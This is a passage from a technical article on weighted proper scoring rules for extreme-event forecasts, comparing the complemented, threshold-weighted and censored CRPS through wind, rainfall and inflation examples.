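which shrinks at the same rate as the shape part. The table keeps the errors of C and D the same and makes the event rarer. C still expects a mean excess of 8 m/s instead of 5, and D still states ten times the true probability.

| True probability | C, shape part (CRPS in m/s) | D, Brier part | D, logarithmic part |
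|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0035 | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 0.00035 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01% | 0.000035 | 0.00000081 | 0.00067 |

With the Brier score as the binary part and a true probability of 1%, the penalty for D's tenfold exaggeration is more than twice the penalty for C's error in the mean. It is less than a quarter of C's penalty at 0.1% and about a fortieth at 0.01%. D scores better than C once the true probability falls below about 0.43%, even if the evaluator keeps measuring in metres per second. With the logarithmic score as the binary part, D's penalty is about 20 times C's in every row.

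Understating the risk is penalized even less. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says one in a million but has the right shape loses one millionth of a point per day. C loses almost 350 times as much for getting the average excess wrong by 3 m/s. So for very rare events the complemented CRPS behaves much like the conditional CRPS, and the binary part, which Holzmann and Klar added to penalize wrong probabilities, has little effect. Their theorem still holds, since it only requires the excess loss to be positive, however small.

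A logarithmic binary part can instead dominate the sum. In simulations by de Punder and colleagues comparing a normal with a fat-tailed Student t distribution, conditional scores lost nearly all their ability to separate the two far out in the tail. The sums could still separate them, but almost entirely because of the binary part, for which de Punder and colleagues used s̄ and the logarithmic score. An evaluator who chose the CRPS because it rewards near misses would then mostly be scoring the probability each forecast gives to the tail.

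### Who sets the balance?

These problems appear to be why software omits the sums. The scoringrules documentation gives two reasons for omitting them, which are that the scales of the two scores may not be compatible and that there is often no canonical choice of binary score. It names the logarithmic score as an exception, because the sum then gives the censored likelihood score, which the package includes. Allen, who describes the weighted scores in a related R package, also mentions such extensions but does not pursue them.

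De Punder and colleagues also object that the choice of s is arbitrary. If a forecast has the right shape on the region, its excess loss under the sum depends only on s, whatever score the evaluator picked for the shape. Someone who prefers the CRPS therefore gets a CRPS for errors in the shape and an unrelated penalty for errors in the region's probability. De Punder and colleagues instead propose applying a single score to a censored forecast, which merges all outcomes outside the region into one.

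The simplest repair is to multiply the Brier part by a positive constant λ with the same units as the data. The theorem still applies, since a positive multiple of a strictly proper score is also strictly proper. Holzmann and Klar's formula in effect sets λ to 1 m/s if the data are in metres per second and to 1 km/h if they are in kilometres per hour. If the evaluator instead fixes λ at 1 m/s and converts it to 3.6 km/h when the data are converted, the ranking no longer depends on the unit.

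The evaluator still has to choose λ, and C beats D only if λ is above 0.43 m/s. Ranking them requires some such choice, because C has the probability exactly right and D has the shape exactly right. Reporting the two parts separately would show this without producing a ranking. An evaluator who needs a ranking could ask the harbour master which forecast would be more useful and set λ accordingly. λ has to be fixed in advance, because forecasters could exploit a λ that depended on their forecasts.

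A constant λ can also offset the fading if it is inversely proportional to the long-run frequency of the event. An evaluator who uses 1 m/s for a 1% event would then use 10 m/s for a 0.1% event. With that change, the losses in the second row of the table become 0.00081 for D and 0.00035 for C, the same ratio as in the first row. This works well if the event's probability is similar every day, but if it varies a lot, the days with the highest probabilities dominate the Brier part.

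Another option is to make the shape part independent of scale. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues propose a scaled version of the weighted CRPS, so that locations with more uncertain forecasts do not dominate an average over many locations. A scaled score might remove the dependence on units, but someone would still have to decide how much an error in the probability should count.

The logarithmic pairing is the most convincing answer to the objection about arbitrariness. Multiplying its binary part by 2 would still give a strictly locally proper score, but the terms with log α would no longer cancel, and the result would no longer be the likelihood of what the evaluator observed. The multiplier of 1 therefore has a justification that λ = 1 m/s lacks. However, the logarithmic pairing requires a forecast density, which an ensemble doesn't supply without smoothing. It can also give infinite penalties,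 and it gives no credit for near misses.

Holzmann and Klar prefer the censored likelihood score for its power in statistical tests. They say one could also recommend the complemented CRPS or the threshold-weighted CRPS where stability matters or where forecasts come as simulated samples. The threshold-weighted CRPS evaluates forecasts of both the probability and the size of an extreme with a single integral, so it needs no λ.

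## Putting the weight inside the CRPS

The *threshold-weighted CRPS*, or twCRPS, starts from the ordinary CRPS, which adds up a Brier score for every threshold z. The twCRPS multiplies each of these Brier scores by a weight before adding them up:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² w(z) dz.

If the weight is 1 above 20 m/s and 0 elsewhere, the score evaluates only the forecast probabilities of exceeding each speed from 20 m/s upwards. How well the forecast distinguishes 5 m/s from 15 m/s does not affect the score.

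### A weight for each threshold

Matheson and Winkler already included this weight in their 1973 report. They imagined an examiner who chooses a probability distribution for the threshold and makes it denser around outcomes of particular interest. The examiner could draw one threshold from this distribution and apply the Brier score at that threshold. Matheson and Winkler preferred to average the score over the whole distribution, which gives the forecaster the same expected penalty.

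The weighted version became popular much later. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, offered it as a replacement for Amisano and Giacomini's weighted test, which forecasters can exploit by exaggerating. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes the twCRPS as the most widely used threshold-weighted score.

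The proof that it is proper takes one line. If the true distribution is G, stating F(z) instead of G(z) raises the expected Brier score at the threshold z by (F(z) − G(z))². The expected excess loss is therefore

∫ ( F(z) − G(z) )² w(z) dz,

which is zero for an honest forecast and can't be negative as long as the weight isn't. The weight may exceed 1, and it doesn't have to total one, provided the integral is finite. If it is positive everywhere, only the true distribution reaches zero, so the score is strictly proper.

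Because the weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, the forecast for every day is scored at every weighted threshold. On a calm day, the score for thresholds above 20 m/s is the integral of (1 − F(z))² over those thresholds, so false alarms worsen the score.

The sober forecaster gives winds above 20 m/s a probability of 1%, and the alarmist gives them 20%. On every day below 20 m/s, the sober forecaster's penalty is 0.00025 and the alarmist's is 0.1. If the wind reaches 25 m/s, the sober forecaster's penalty is 4.94 and the alarmist's is 3.84. The alarmist's penalty is therefore about 1.1 lower on such a day but about 0.1 higher on each day below 20 m/s. If the sober forecaster is right, the alarmist's average penalty is higher by 0.19² × 2.5, or about 0.09.

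The score also doesn't jump at the threshold. For the sober forecaster, a wind of 19.9 m/s gives a penalty of 0.00025 and one of 20.1 m/s gives 0.098. Under the complemented CRPS, the same change in wind speed raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 3.38.

Because the twCRPS is linear in the weight, evaluators can split the ordinary CRPS into parts. For example, the twCRPS for thresholds up to 20 m/s and the twCRPS for thresholds above 20 m/s add up to the CRPS, so evaluators can see which range a forecaster's advantage comes from. Gneiting and Ranjan used a graphical version of this decomposition to identify the strengths and weaknesses of a forecasting method. Linearity also makes the twCRPS preference preserving, like the penalized weighted likelihood.

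### Transforming the forecast and the outcome

A second formula makes the twCRPS easy to compute for ensembles. According to Allen, evaluators often relied on ad hoc implementations until recently. The formula uses a function v whose slope is the weight w, so v(b) − v(a) is the integral of w from a to b. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) call v the *chaining function* in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*.

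For any two values, |v(x) − v(y)| is the total weight of the thresholds that lie between them. Now let X be a random draw from the forecast. A threshold z lies between X and the outcome y if exactly one of the two is at most z, and the probability of this is |F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}|. Adding up over all thresholds gives

E|v(X) − v(y)| = ∫ |F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}| w(z) dz.

For two independent draws X and X′, the probability that exactly one is at most z is 2F(z)(1 − F(z)), so

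½ E|v(X) − v(X′)| = ∫ F(z)(1 − F(z)) w(z) dz.

Subtract the second line from the first. At thresholds below the outcome, the difference is F − F(1 − F) = F². At the other thresholds, it is (1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)². These are the two values of the squared term in the twCRPS, so

twCRPS(F, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|.

This is the second formula for the ordinary CRPS, with v(X) and v(y) in place of X and y. An evaluator can therefore apply v to the forecast and the outcome, then compute the CRPS as usual.

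If the weight is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, one possible choice is v(x) = max(x, t), which raises every value below t to t and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 16 m/s, an ensemble of five peak winds of 11, 14, 17, 19 and 24 m/s becomes 16, 16, 17, 19 and 24 m/s. The table gives the calculation for a gusty day and a calmer one.

| | Wind peaks at 20 m/s | Wind peaks at 13 m/s |
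|---|---|---|
| Transformed outcome | 20 | 16 |
| Distances from the members | 4, 4, 3, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 8 |
| Average distance | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Half the average distance between members | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| twCRPS (m/s) | 1.68 | 0.88 |

The integral gives the same result. On the calmer day, the ensemble's probability that the peak exceeds a given speed is 3/5 for speeds between 16 and 17 m/s, 2/5 between 17 and 19, and 1/5 between 19 and 24. Multiplying each squared error by the width of its interval gives 0.36, 0.32 and 0.20, which total 0.88. A peak of 5 m/s would also have scored 0.88.

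The conditional CRPS would drop the members at 11 and 14 m/s. The twCRPS moves them to 16 m/s, where they still count towards the forecast probability of staying below the threshold. It is therefore defined even if no member exceeds the threshold. The conditional CRPS was undefined for the earlier ensemble of 12, 15 and 21 m/s, with a threshold of 22 m/s and an observed wind of 25 m/s. The twCRPS moves all three members to 22 m/s and gives a score of 3 m/s.

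Other weights stretch or compress the scale. If winds between 16 and 20 m/s have a weight of 0.5 and stronger winds a weight of 1, the distance between 17 and 19 m/s counts as 1 m/s, while the distance between 21 and 23 m/s still counts as 2 m/s.

### Errors in the probability and errors in the size

Forecast C again overstates only the mean excess above 20 m/s (8 m/s instead of 5), and D only the exceedance probability (10% instead of 1%). To compute the expected excess loss under the twCRPS, integrate the squared difference between the true and the stated exceedance probabilities from 20 m/s upwards. With x for the excess, this gives

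C: ∫ ( 0.01e^(−x/8) − 0.01e^(−x/5) )² dx = 0.01² × 9/26 ≈ 0.000035
D: ∫ ( 0.10e^(−x/5) − 0.01e^(−x/5) )² dx = 0.09² × 5/2 ≈ 0.020.

Changing the unit multiplies both losses by the same factor, because the whole score is in the units of the outcome. The ranking stays the same, unlike under the complemented CRPS:

| Score | Unit | Loss of C | Loss of D | D's loss divided by C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
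| twCRPS | m/s | 0.000035 | 0.020 | 585 |
| twCRPS | km/h | 0.00012 | 0.073 | 585 |
| Complemented CRPS | m/s | 0.0035 | 0.0081 | 2.3 |
| Complemented CRPS | km/h | 0.0125 | 0.0081 | 0.65 |

Rescaling the weight or making the event rarer doesn't change the ranking either. If the true probability falls to 0.1% and D still overstates it tenfold, both losses shrink to a hundredth of their previous size, so D's loss is still 585 times C's.

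The twCRPS has no arbitrary constant, but it fixes the relative weight of the two kinds of error, and it penalizes errors in the probability heavily. The conditional CRPS compares conditional probabilities, and C's error in those is large. The twCRPS compares the unconditional probabilities of exceeding each speed, where C is never wrong by more than 0.17 percentage points, while D is wrong by 9 percentage points at 20 m/s.

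A forecast with the right shape has the same loss as C if it gives the exceedance a probability of 1.37% instead of 1%, so overstating the probability by 37% is as bad as overstating the mean excess by 60%. Under the complemented CRPS in metres per second, the forecast would have to give a probability of 6.9% to be as bad as C.

This ranking makes sense for a harbour master who mainly wants to know how often to close the port, because D's false alarms are then the bigger problem, but not for an engineer designing a crane to last a century. At 50.7 m/s, a speed that the wind exceeds on about one day in 130 years, C and D both overstate the exceedance probability tenfold, and C is worse at higher speeds. These errors hardly affect the twCRPS because all the probabilities involved are tiny.

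The weighted CRPS integrates Brier scores over thresholds, so it measures absolute rather than relative errors in probability. Giving more weight to the highest thresholds shifts the emphasis towards the far tail, but the error at each threshold is still absolute.

### When the region is an interval

Holzmann and Klar show in Theorem 4 that the twCRPS is localizing and strictly locally proper if the weight is 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. With such a weight, it therefore does what they designed the complemented CRPS to do, without adding a second score.

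To prove this, suppose two forecasts agree on all outcomes above r. They then give the same probability of exceeding each z from r upwards, and so the same F(z), which is one minus that probability. The twCRPS depends on a forecast only through these values of F(z), so it gives both forecasts the same score. Conversely, a forecast F does as well as the truth G only if the integral of (F(z) − G(z))² above r is zero. F and G must then agree at every threshold from r upwards, which fixes both the shape of the tail and its total probability.

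Whether the region includes r itself doesn't affect the twCRPS, because a single threshold has no width in the integral. But it can matter a lot to the conditional CRPS if the forecast gives r a positive probability. For rainfall with a threshold of zero, for example, including r means keeping all the dry days.

The theorem does not extend to intervals, as Pelenis showed. Suppose that a weight of 1 on inflation between 1% and 3% expresses an interest in that range only, and compare two forecasts with the same shape inside it:

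| Forecast | Below 1% | Between 1% and 3% | Above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Q | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The forecasts assign the same probabilities within the region of interest, so a localizing score would score them equally. But F(z) includes the probability of inflation below 1%, so it is 20 percentage points lower under Q at every threshold in the interval. If P is the true distribution, Q's expected twCRPS is worse by 0.2² × 2 = 0.08.

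With a one-sided region, all the outcomes outside it lie on the same side, and their total probability follows from the probability the forecast gives to the region. An interval has outcomes on both sides, so its probability fixes only their combined total. The score also depends on how that total is split between values below and above the interval, because the chaining function moves all values below 1% to 1% and all values above 3% to 3%. De Punder and colleagues likewise describe the twCRPS as assigning the outside probability to the two endpoints.

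They add that scores which are not localizing can have merits. A central bank might well want to penalise a forecaster who expected inflation to overshoot when it undershot, even if the bank is mainly interested in the range in between. The twCRPS on an interval takes some account of what lies outside the interval, but it is still proper, so it does not reward dishonesty.

The opposite region, below 1% and above 3%, causes no such difficulty. Two forecasts that agree on both tails also agree on F(z) there, so the argument for Theorem 4 still works. But the chaining function now collapses the interval between 1% and 3% to a single point. If a forecaster says inflation will be exactly 3.1% and it turns out to be 0.9%, the penalty is only 0.2 percentage points. Someone who cares which side of the target inflation falls on would find this score too lenient.

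Pelenis proposed a variant, the incremental CRPS, which is strictly locally proper for intervals. Its integral is infinite for one-sided regions, according to Holzmann and Klar, so it can't replace the twCRPS for gales or heavy losses.

### Weighting quantiles, or changing the score at each threshold

The CRPS is also an integral over quantiles, and Gneiting and Ranjan put a weight inside that version as well. The quantile at level α is the value that the outcome stays below with probability α. For a stated quantile q, the quantile score is

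2α(y − q) if the outcome y is at or above q, and 2(1 − α)(q − y) if it is below.

Adding this score over all levels from 0 to 1 gives the CRPS, at least for continuous forecasts. The *quantile-weighted CRPS* first multiplies the score at each level α by a weight v(α). Matheson and Winkler had described this construction too. Their example was a newspaper seller deciding how many copies to order, and they suggested a U-shaped weight for examiners who care about both tails.

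The weight now applies to probability levels, so the region of interest depends on the forecast. Suppose only levels of 99% and above count. The sober forecaster's 99% quantile is 20 m/s and the alarmist's is 35 m/s, so the evaluator grades them on different ranges of wind. If the wind peaks at 10 m/s, the quantile scores at the 99% level are 0.2 for the sober forecaster and 0.5 for the alarmist. If it peaks at 25 m/s, the scores are 9.9 and 0.2.

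Holzmann and Klar therefore don't count the quantile-weighted CRPS as a weighted scoring rule in their sense, so the question of whether it is localizing doesn't arise. If the distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing, a forecast still does as well as the true distribution exactly when all its quantiles from the chosen level upwards are correct. Quantile weighting suits a bank that reports value-at-risk, which is a quantile, better than a harbour master who has to stop a crane at a fixed wind speed. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel point out that an evaluator could weight thresholds and quantiles in the same score.

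The *continuous ranked logarithmic score* also integrates over thresholds, but it replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score. According to scoringrules, Tödter and Ahrens introduced it in 2012, along with a threshold-weighted version. At each threshold z, the penalty is −log F(z) if the outcome is at most z and −log(1 − F(z)) otherwise. Matheson and Winkler had noted that the unweighted integral may not exist for the logarithmic score, which was one of their reasons for introducing a weight.

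The logarithmic version responds to relative errors, so it treats C and D more equally. With a weight of 1 above 20 m/s, C's expected excess loss is about 0.011 and D's is about 0.35, a ratio of 31 instead of 585. This version would suit the crane engineer better if the forecast is a smooth distribution. A raw ensemble gets an infinite penalty whenever the wind exceeds both the threshold and the highest member, because the ensemble gave zero probability to the speeds in between. With the five members above, a peak of 25 m/s would incur this penalty.

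### Forecasts that consist of a single number

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes when forecasters give a single number. Robert Taggart of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology found one in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*. His method also weights thresholds and, unlike conditioning, doesn't require the full distribution.

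The absolute error is the simplest case. The distance |x − y| between the forecast x and the outcome y is the length of the range of thresholds between them. Counting only the part of that range above a chosen value a gives |max(x, a) − max(y, a)|, which is also the twCRPS of a forecast that puts all its probability on x. Forecasters still minimise its expected value by reporting their median.

Putting the weight inside the CRPS removes the dilemma from the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, in which the extremist had a lower absolute error than the perfect forecaster on outcomes above 1.64. If the evaluator keeps all the days and counts only the part of each error above 1.64, the expected errors are about 0.02 for the perfect forecaster and 0.85 for the extremist.

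For forecasts of the mean, Taggart splits the squared error by threshold:

(x − y)² = 2 ∫ |y − θ| dθ, integrated over all θ between x and y.

Keeping only the thresholds θ ≥ a gives the part of the squared error from the region of interest. In the earlier rainfall example, with a = 20 mm, this part is 2 ∫₂₀²⁵ (25 − θ) dθ = 25 for the missed heavy rain and 2 ∫₂₀²⁵ (θ − 10) dθ = 125 for the false alarm.

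A forecaster can't exploit the weighting. At any one threshold θ, the loss depends on the forecast only through whether it is above or below θ. If the forecast is above, the expected loss comes from outcomes below θ, and if it is below, from outcomes above θ. The first expected loss minus the second is θ minus the mean of the forecaster's distribution, so the forecaster should go above θ exactly when the mean is above θ. Reporting the mean does this at every threshold, so it is optimal for any choice of non-negative weights.

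However, other forecasts can sometimes score as well as the honest one. If the mean is 5 mm and only thresholds above 20 mm count, any forecast up to 20 mm does equally well. A weight that is positive everywhere removes these ties.

Taggart interprets each threshold θ as the price in an investment decision. An investor can pay θ for something that will turn out to be worth y, and does so only if the forecast x exceeds θ. If x and y fall on opposite sides of θ, the investor either loses money or misses a profit, and the cost is |y − θ| in both cases. The weighted score is proportional to the average cost over all investors, with more weight on those whose price lies in the region of interest.

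Scoring only the cases with large forecasts can reward exaggeration as well as understatement. Suppose an agency compares rainfall forecasting systems A and B only in hours when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm or more. If B's mean is below 20 mm but A's forecast looks bad, B's operators can raise its forecast to 20 mm so that the hour counts.

A simulation with 10,000 cases shows what the split can reveal. System A was more accurate for outcomes below 10 and system B for outcomes above 10:

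| Part of the squared error | System A | System B | 95% confidence interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thresholds | 4.14 | 4.02 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
| Thresholds below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 | −2.16 to −1.92 |
| Thresholds from 10 upwards | 3.53 | 1.36 | 1.97 to 2.36 |

A and B do not differ clearly in ordinary squared error, because two large differences cancel out. Taggart suggests using A when both forecasts are below 10, B when both are above 10, and perhaps their average when they fall on opposite sides of 10.

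The method also covers quantiles, expectiles (a generalisation of the mean that can penalise errors in one direction more than in the other) and Huber means, which lie between the mean and the median. Taggart applied the same weight to several kinds of forecast for daily rainfall in Sydney from July 2018 to June 2020. The weight rose from 0 at 35.8 mm to 1 at 42.2 mm, amounts that the city exceeds about 12 and 6 times a year. Of the Bureau's two systems, BoM had better 90% quantile forecasts one and two days ahead but worse 25% quantile forecasts one day ahead. Its full predictive distributions were only marginally better. These rankings are tentative because two years contain only about 24 days above the lower amount, but they show that a system can be better at one kind of heavy-rain forecast and worse at another.

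## Censoring outcomes outside the region

The twCRPS needs no second score, but it is a version of only the CRPS, and it isn't localizing when the region of interest is an interval. De Punder and colleagues (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2026) give a method that works for a wide range of strictly proper scores. They replace every outcome outside the region with a single symbol, ∗, and assign it all the probability that the forecast gave to those outcomes. Then they apply the original score once.

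Statisticians call this *censoring*. In a five-year medical study, for example, researchers know the survival time of each patient who died, but only that the others lived more than five years.

If only gales and storms matter, censoring turns a forecast of 60% calm, 30% breeze, 8% gale and 2% storm into 90% ∗, 8% gale and 2% storm. On a calm or breezy day, the evaluator records ∗. A forecast that swaps the probabilities of calm and breeze has the same censored version, so it gets the same score. Conditioning on a gale or storm would instead give 80% gale and 20% storm, which no longer shows how likely either was.

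### Jim, Pam and the six balls

De Punder and colleagues explain the need for this with a game. A vase holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. He and his friend Pam know that there are six balls in these three colours, but not how many of each. The table gives their guesses and each one's expected excess loss under the logarithmic score, before and after censoring.

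| | Silver | Orange | Blue | Excess loss, three colours | Excess loss, silver or ∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Jim | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.318 | 0 |
| Pam | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.116 | 0.070 |

Pam has the better forecast of the colour. She is exactly right that half the balls in the vase are blue, while Jim thinks only one is. But Jim only cares whether the ball is silver, because he wins on silver and loses on both orange and blue. He correctly puts the chance of winning at one in six, while Pam puts it at one in three. Her accuracy on blue makes up for her error on silver until censoring merges orange and blue into a single outcome.

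A conditional score could not distinguish the two forecasts, because both give silver a probability of 1 once the ball is known to be silver. If the evaluator added a binary score, only that score would distinguish them.

### Weights between 0 and 1

For a general weight function, imagine that the evaluator keeps an outcome y with probability w(y) and otherwise records ∗. The forecast gets the same treatment. Its density f becomes w(z)f(z), and the symbol receives the remaining probability 1 − α, where α = ∫ w(z) f(z) dz. With F_c for this censored forecast, the score is the average over the evaluator's random choice:

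S_c(F, y) = w(y) S(F_c, y) + (1 − w(y)) S(F_c, ∗).

Suppose gales have a weight of 0.5 and storms a weight of 1. The forecast above becomes 4% gale, 2% storm and 94% ∗. On a gale day, the logarithmic version gives −0.5 log 0.04 − 0.5 log 0.94, or 1.64.

The proof that the score is strictly locally proper is short. If outcomes follow the density g, with an average weight of β, the expected score is

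∫ S(F_c, y) w(y) g(y) dy + (1 − β) S(F_c, ∗).

This is the expected original score of F_c when outcomes follow the censored truth G_c. Since the original score is strictly proper, the expected score is lowest only if F_c = G_c. This requires w(z)f(z) = w(z)g(z) everywhere, so f equals g wherever the weight is positive. Unlike conditioning, censoring doesn't rescale the densities, so it leaves no free constant.

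For the logarithmic score, the formula gives the censored likelihood score, apart from a term w(y) log w(y) that is the same for every forecaster. The censored likelihood score is therefore both a censored score and one of Holzmann and Klar's sums.

### A number in place of the symbol

The logarithmic score uses only the probability assigned to ∗. The CRPS also uses distances, and the distance between 18 m/s and ∗ is undefined. De Punder and colleagues therefore replace ∗ with a real number.

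The value that stands for outcomes outside the region must be one to which no forecast gives positive probability inside the region. If "silver" stood for every losing ball in Jim's game, all censored forecasts would give silver probability 1 and score the same. When the forecasts have densities, no single value has positive probability, so any number works in theory.

For a region above a threshold r, de Punder and colleagues recommend moving everything below r up to r. The twCRPS does the same, so it is identical to the censored CRPS.

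The choice of stand-in matters more than one would expect from the theory. For the earlier ensemble of 11, 14, 17, 19 and 24 m/s, with a threshold of 16 m/s and a peak of 20 m/s, a stand-in of 16 m/s gives the twCRPS of 1.68. A stand-in of 0 m/s moves the two lowest members to zero and raises the score to 4.24. The difference is 16 × (2/5)², or 16 times the Brier score for exceeding the threshold. In general, a stand-in d below the threshold adds d times that Brier score. The distance d works like the constant λ that an evaluator needs to balance the complemented CRPS, so censoring the CRPS removes the arbitrary second score only if everyone agrees to put the stand-in at the threshold.

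When the region is an interval, De Punder and colleagues divide the probability a forecast assigns outside it between the two endpoints, in fixed shares that are the same for every forecaster. In their applications, the lower endpoint's share is the proportion of past observations below that endpoint. If the outcome falls outside the interval, the score is the average of the scores for the two endpoints, weighted by the same shares.

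The twCRPS also moves the outside probability to the endpoints, but divides it between them in the same proportions as the forecast. The effect shows in an example from the paper, where outcomes fall into three ranges of equal width, only the middle one matters, and each forecast spreads its probability evenly within each range. The last two columns give expected excess losses, where the censored CRPS divides the outside probability equally between the endpoints.

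| Forecast | Below | Middle | Above | twCRPS | Censored CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Right in the middle | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.040 | 0 |
| Wrong in the middle | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The twCRPS gives a better score to the forecast that is wrong about the range of interest, because that forecast has the correct probability for the range below it. De Punder and colleagues call this a localization bias.

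They concede that the twCRPS may be the better choice for someone who cares whether an outcome outside the middle range is too low or too high, because a weight on outcomes can capture that distinction only if it is also positive in the outer ranges. Their simulations also show that non-localizing scores can be statistically competitive.

When the region consists of both tails, such as inflation below 1% or above 3%, censoring has a clearer advantage. De Punder and colleagues replace every value between the tails with 2%, the middle of the interval. Values in the tails are unchanged, so a forecast of exactly 3.1% followed by an outcome of 0.9% receives a penalty of 2.2 percentage points, instead of 0.2 under the twCRPS.

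### One score or two

Like censoring, Holzmann and Klar's sum uses the shape of the forecast on the region and its total probability there, but it combines the two differently. D(G, F) is the expected excess loss under the original score of stating F when the truth is G, and d(β, α) is the same quantity under the binary score.

| Construction | What it keeps | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|
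| Conditioning | Shape | β D(G_w, F_w) |
| Conditioning plus a binary score | Shape and probability, scored separately | β D(G_w, F_w) + d(β, α) |
| Censoring | Shape and probability, scored together | D(G_c, F_c) |

Only the last row applies the evaluator's measure of error to every part of the forecast that matters. For the logarithmic score, that measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the censored distributions. The sum with a logarithmic binary score gives the same result, but the sum with s̄ does not.

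De Punder and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Brehmer and Gneiting that explains why conditioning alone falls short. An evaluator can make an improper score proper by finding the best report under that score for someone who believes F, then scoring that report instead of F. Brehmer and Gneiting call this *properization*. Under the simple weighted score w(y)S(F, y), the best report is the weighted distribution F_w, so properization produces the conditional score. The sober forecaster and the alarmist have the same best report, so they receive the same conditional score.

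Scoring shape and probability together rather than separately can change a ranking. In the earlier example, gales and storms have true probabilities of 8% and 2%. One forecast gives 5% to each, so it is wrong only about severity. Another overstates both probabilities fivefold. The table gives their expected excess losses under Brier's original score, which adds up the squared errors over all categories, and under the sum, which uses the modern Brier score as its binary part. It covers these probabilities first and then an event that is ten times rarer.

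| Probability of a gale or storm | Error | Conditional score plus Brier score | Censored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Severity | 0.018 | 0.0018 |
| 10% | Fivefold overstatement | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 1% | Severity | 0.0018 | 0.000018 |
| 1% | Fivefold overstatement | 0.0016 | 0.0027 |

The sum penalizes the overstatement more than the severity error at 10%, but less at 1%. Using Brier's original version for the binary part too would double that part's contribution and reverse the ranking at 1%. Under the censored score, the penalty for the overstatement is about 150 times that for the severity error in both cases. Censoring therefore keeps the balance between the two errors stable, but gives much more weight to the probability. With the censored likelihood score, the ratio at 10% is about 19, so the evaluator still decides how the two kinds of error compare by choosing which score to censor.

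For continuous outcomes, censoring the quadratic score also brings back the problem with units. Recording the wind in km/h instead of m/s divides the integrated squared difference between densities inside the region by 3.6. The squared difference in the probability of ∗ stays the same, so the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on the unit. The logarithmic score and the CRPS don't have this problem, provided the evaluator converts the stand-in value along with the data.

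The two constructions also score calm days differently. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance of winds above 20 m/s, but one expects an average excess of 5 m/s and the other 15 m/s. On a calm day, the complemented CRPS gives both a penalty of 0.0001. The twCRPS, which is the censored CRPS here, gives penalties of 0.00025 and 0.00075, so the forecast of stronger winds receives three times the penalty. In a review of verification tools for weather warnings, Allen and colleagues count this in favour of the twCRPS.

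### Forecasts of several quantities at once

Damage often comes from a combination of events. Three days of moderate rain can flood a valley even if no single day is extreme. Allen and colleagues extend the twCRPS to such cases with a family known as *kernel scores*, which replace the distance |x − x′| in the second formula for the CRPS with another measure of dissimilarity, ρ(x, x′):

S(F, y) = E ρ(X, y) − ½ E ρ(X, X′).

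Here ρ, the *kernel*, is zero when its two arguments are equal. The score is proper if, for any set of points x_i and any numbers c_i that total zero,

∑ c_i c_j ρ(x_i, x_j) ≤ 0, summed over all pairs i and j.

Let c_i be the forecast probability of x_i minus its true probability. These differences total zero, so if ρ is negative definite, the sum of c_i c_j ρ(x_i, x_j) over all i and j can't be positive. The expected excess loss is minus one half of this sum, so it can't be negative. For a yes-or-no event, setting ρ to 1 when the two outcomes differ and 0 when they match gives the Brier score.

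With several quantities, each outcome is a point in space, such as the rainfall on three successive days. Using the straight-line distance between points as ρ gives the *energy score*, the usual extension of the CRPS. Several studies have found that it mostly reflects how good the forecast is for each quantity separately. The *variogram score* concentrates on how the quantities vary together. It takes the difference between each pair of components, raises its absolute value to a power p, and compares the forecast mean with the observed value:

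∑ h_ij ( E|X_i − X_j|^p − |y_i − y_j|^p )².

The constants h_ij set the weight of each pair. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. For example, adding 10 mm to every day of a correct forecast leaves all the differences, and therefore the score, unchanged.

Both are kernel scores, so an evaluator can weight them as in the twCRPS, by applying a chaining function v to the forecast and the outcome before computing the score. In one dimension, the weight determines v up to a constant, but in several dimensions, many chaining functions fit the same weight.

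Suppose the weight is 1 if at least 25 mm of rain falls on each of three days and 0 otherwise. Rainfall of 30, 10 and 40 mm lies outside the region because the second day has less than 25 mm. One transformation sends every outside point to (25, 25, 25). Another raises each component to at least 25 mm, which gives (30, 25, 40). Both leave points inside the region unchanged, and both become max(x, 25) when there is only one day. But only the first gives a localizing score, because it sends all outside points to the same place. With smooth weights, there is even less guidance on which transformation to choose. Allen and colleagues suggest integrating the weight along each dimension separately, which works for some weights but is one of several options.

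Their alternative, *vertical re-scaling*, needs no transformation. It multiplies the dissimilarity of two points by both of their weights, giving ρ(x, x′)w(x)w(x′). Applied directly to ordinary distances, it can reward dishonest forecasts. If a forecaster is sure of a calm day, an honest forecast scores zero, but a forecast of 20 or 60 m/s with equal probability scores a better −10. This happens because the calm outcome has no weight, while the formula still subtracts a term for the forecast's spread.

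Allen and colleagues restore propriety by choosing a centre x₀ and adding

( E[ρ(X, x₀)w(X)] − ρ(y, x₀)w(y) ) × ( E w(X) − w(y) ).

With x₀ at 20 m/s, this adds 20 to the dishonest forecast's score, for a total of 10, and nothing to the honest forecast's score. For a 0/1 weight, moving every point outside the region to x₀ gives the same score, so this is also the censored score with x₀ as the stand-in.

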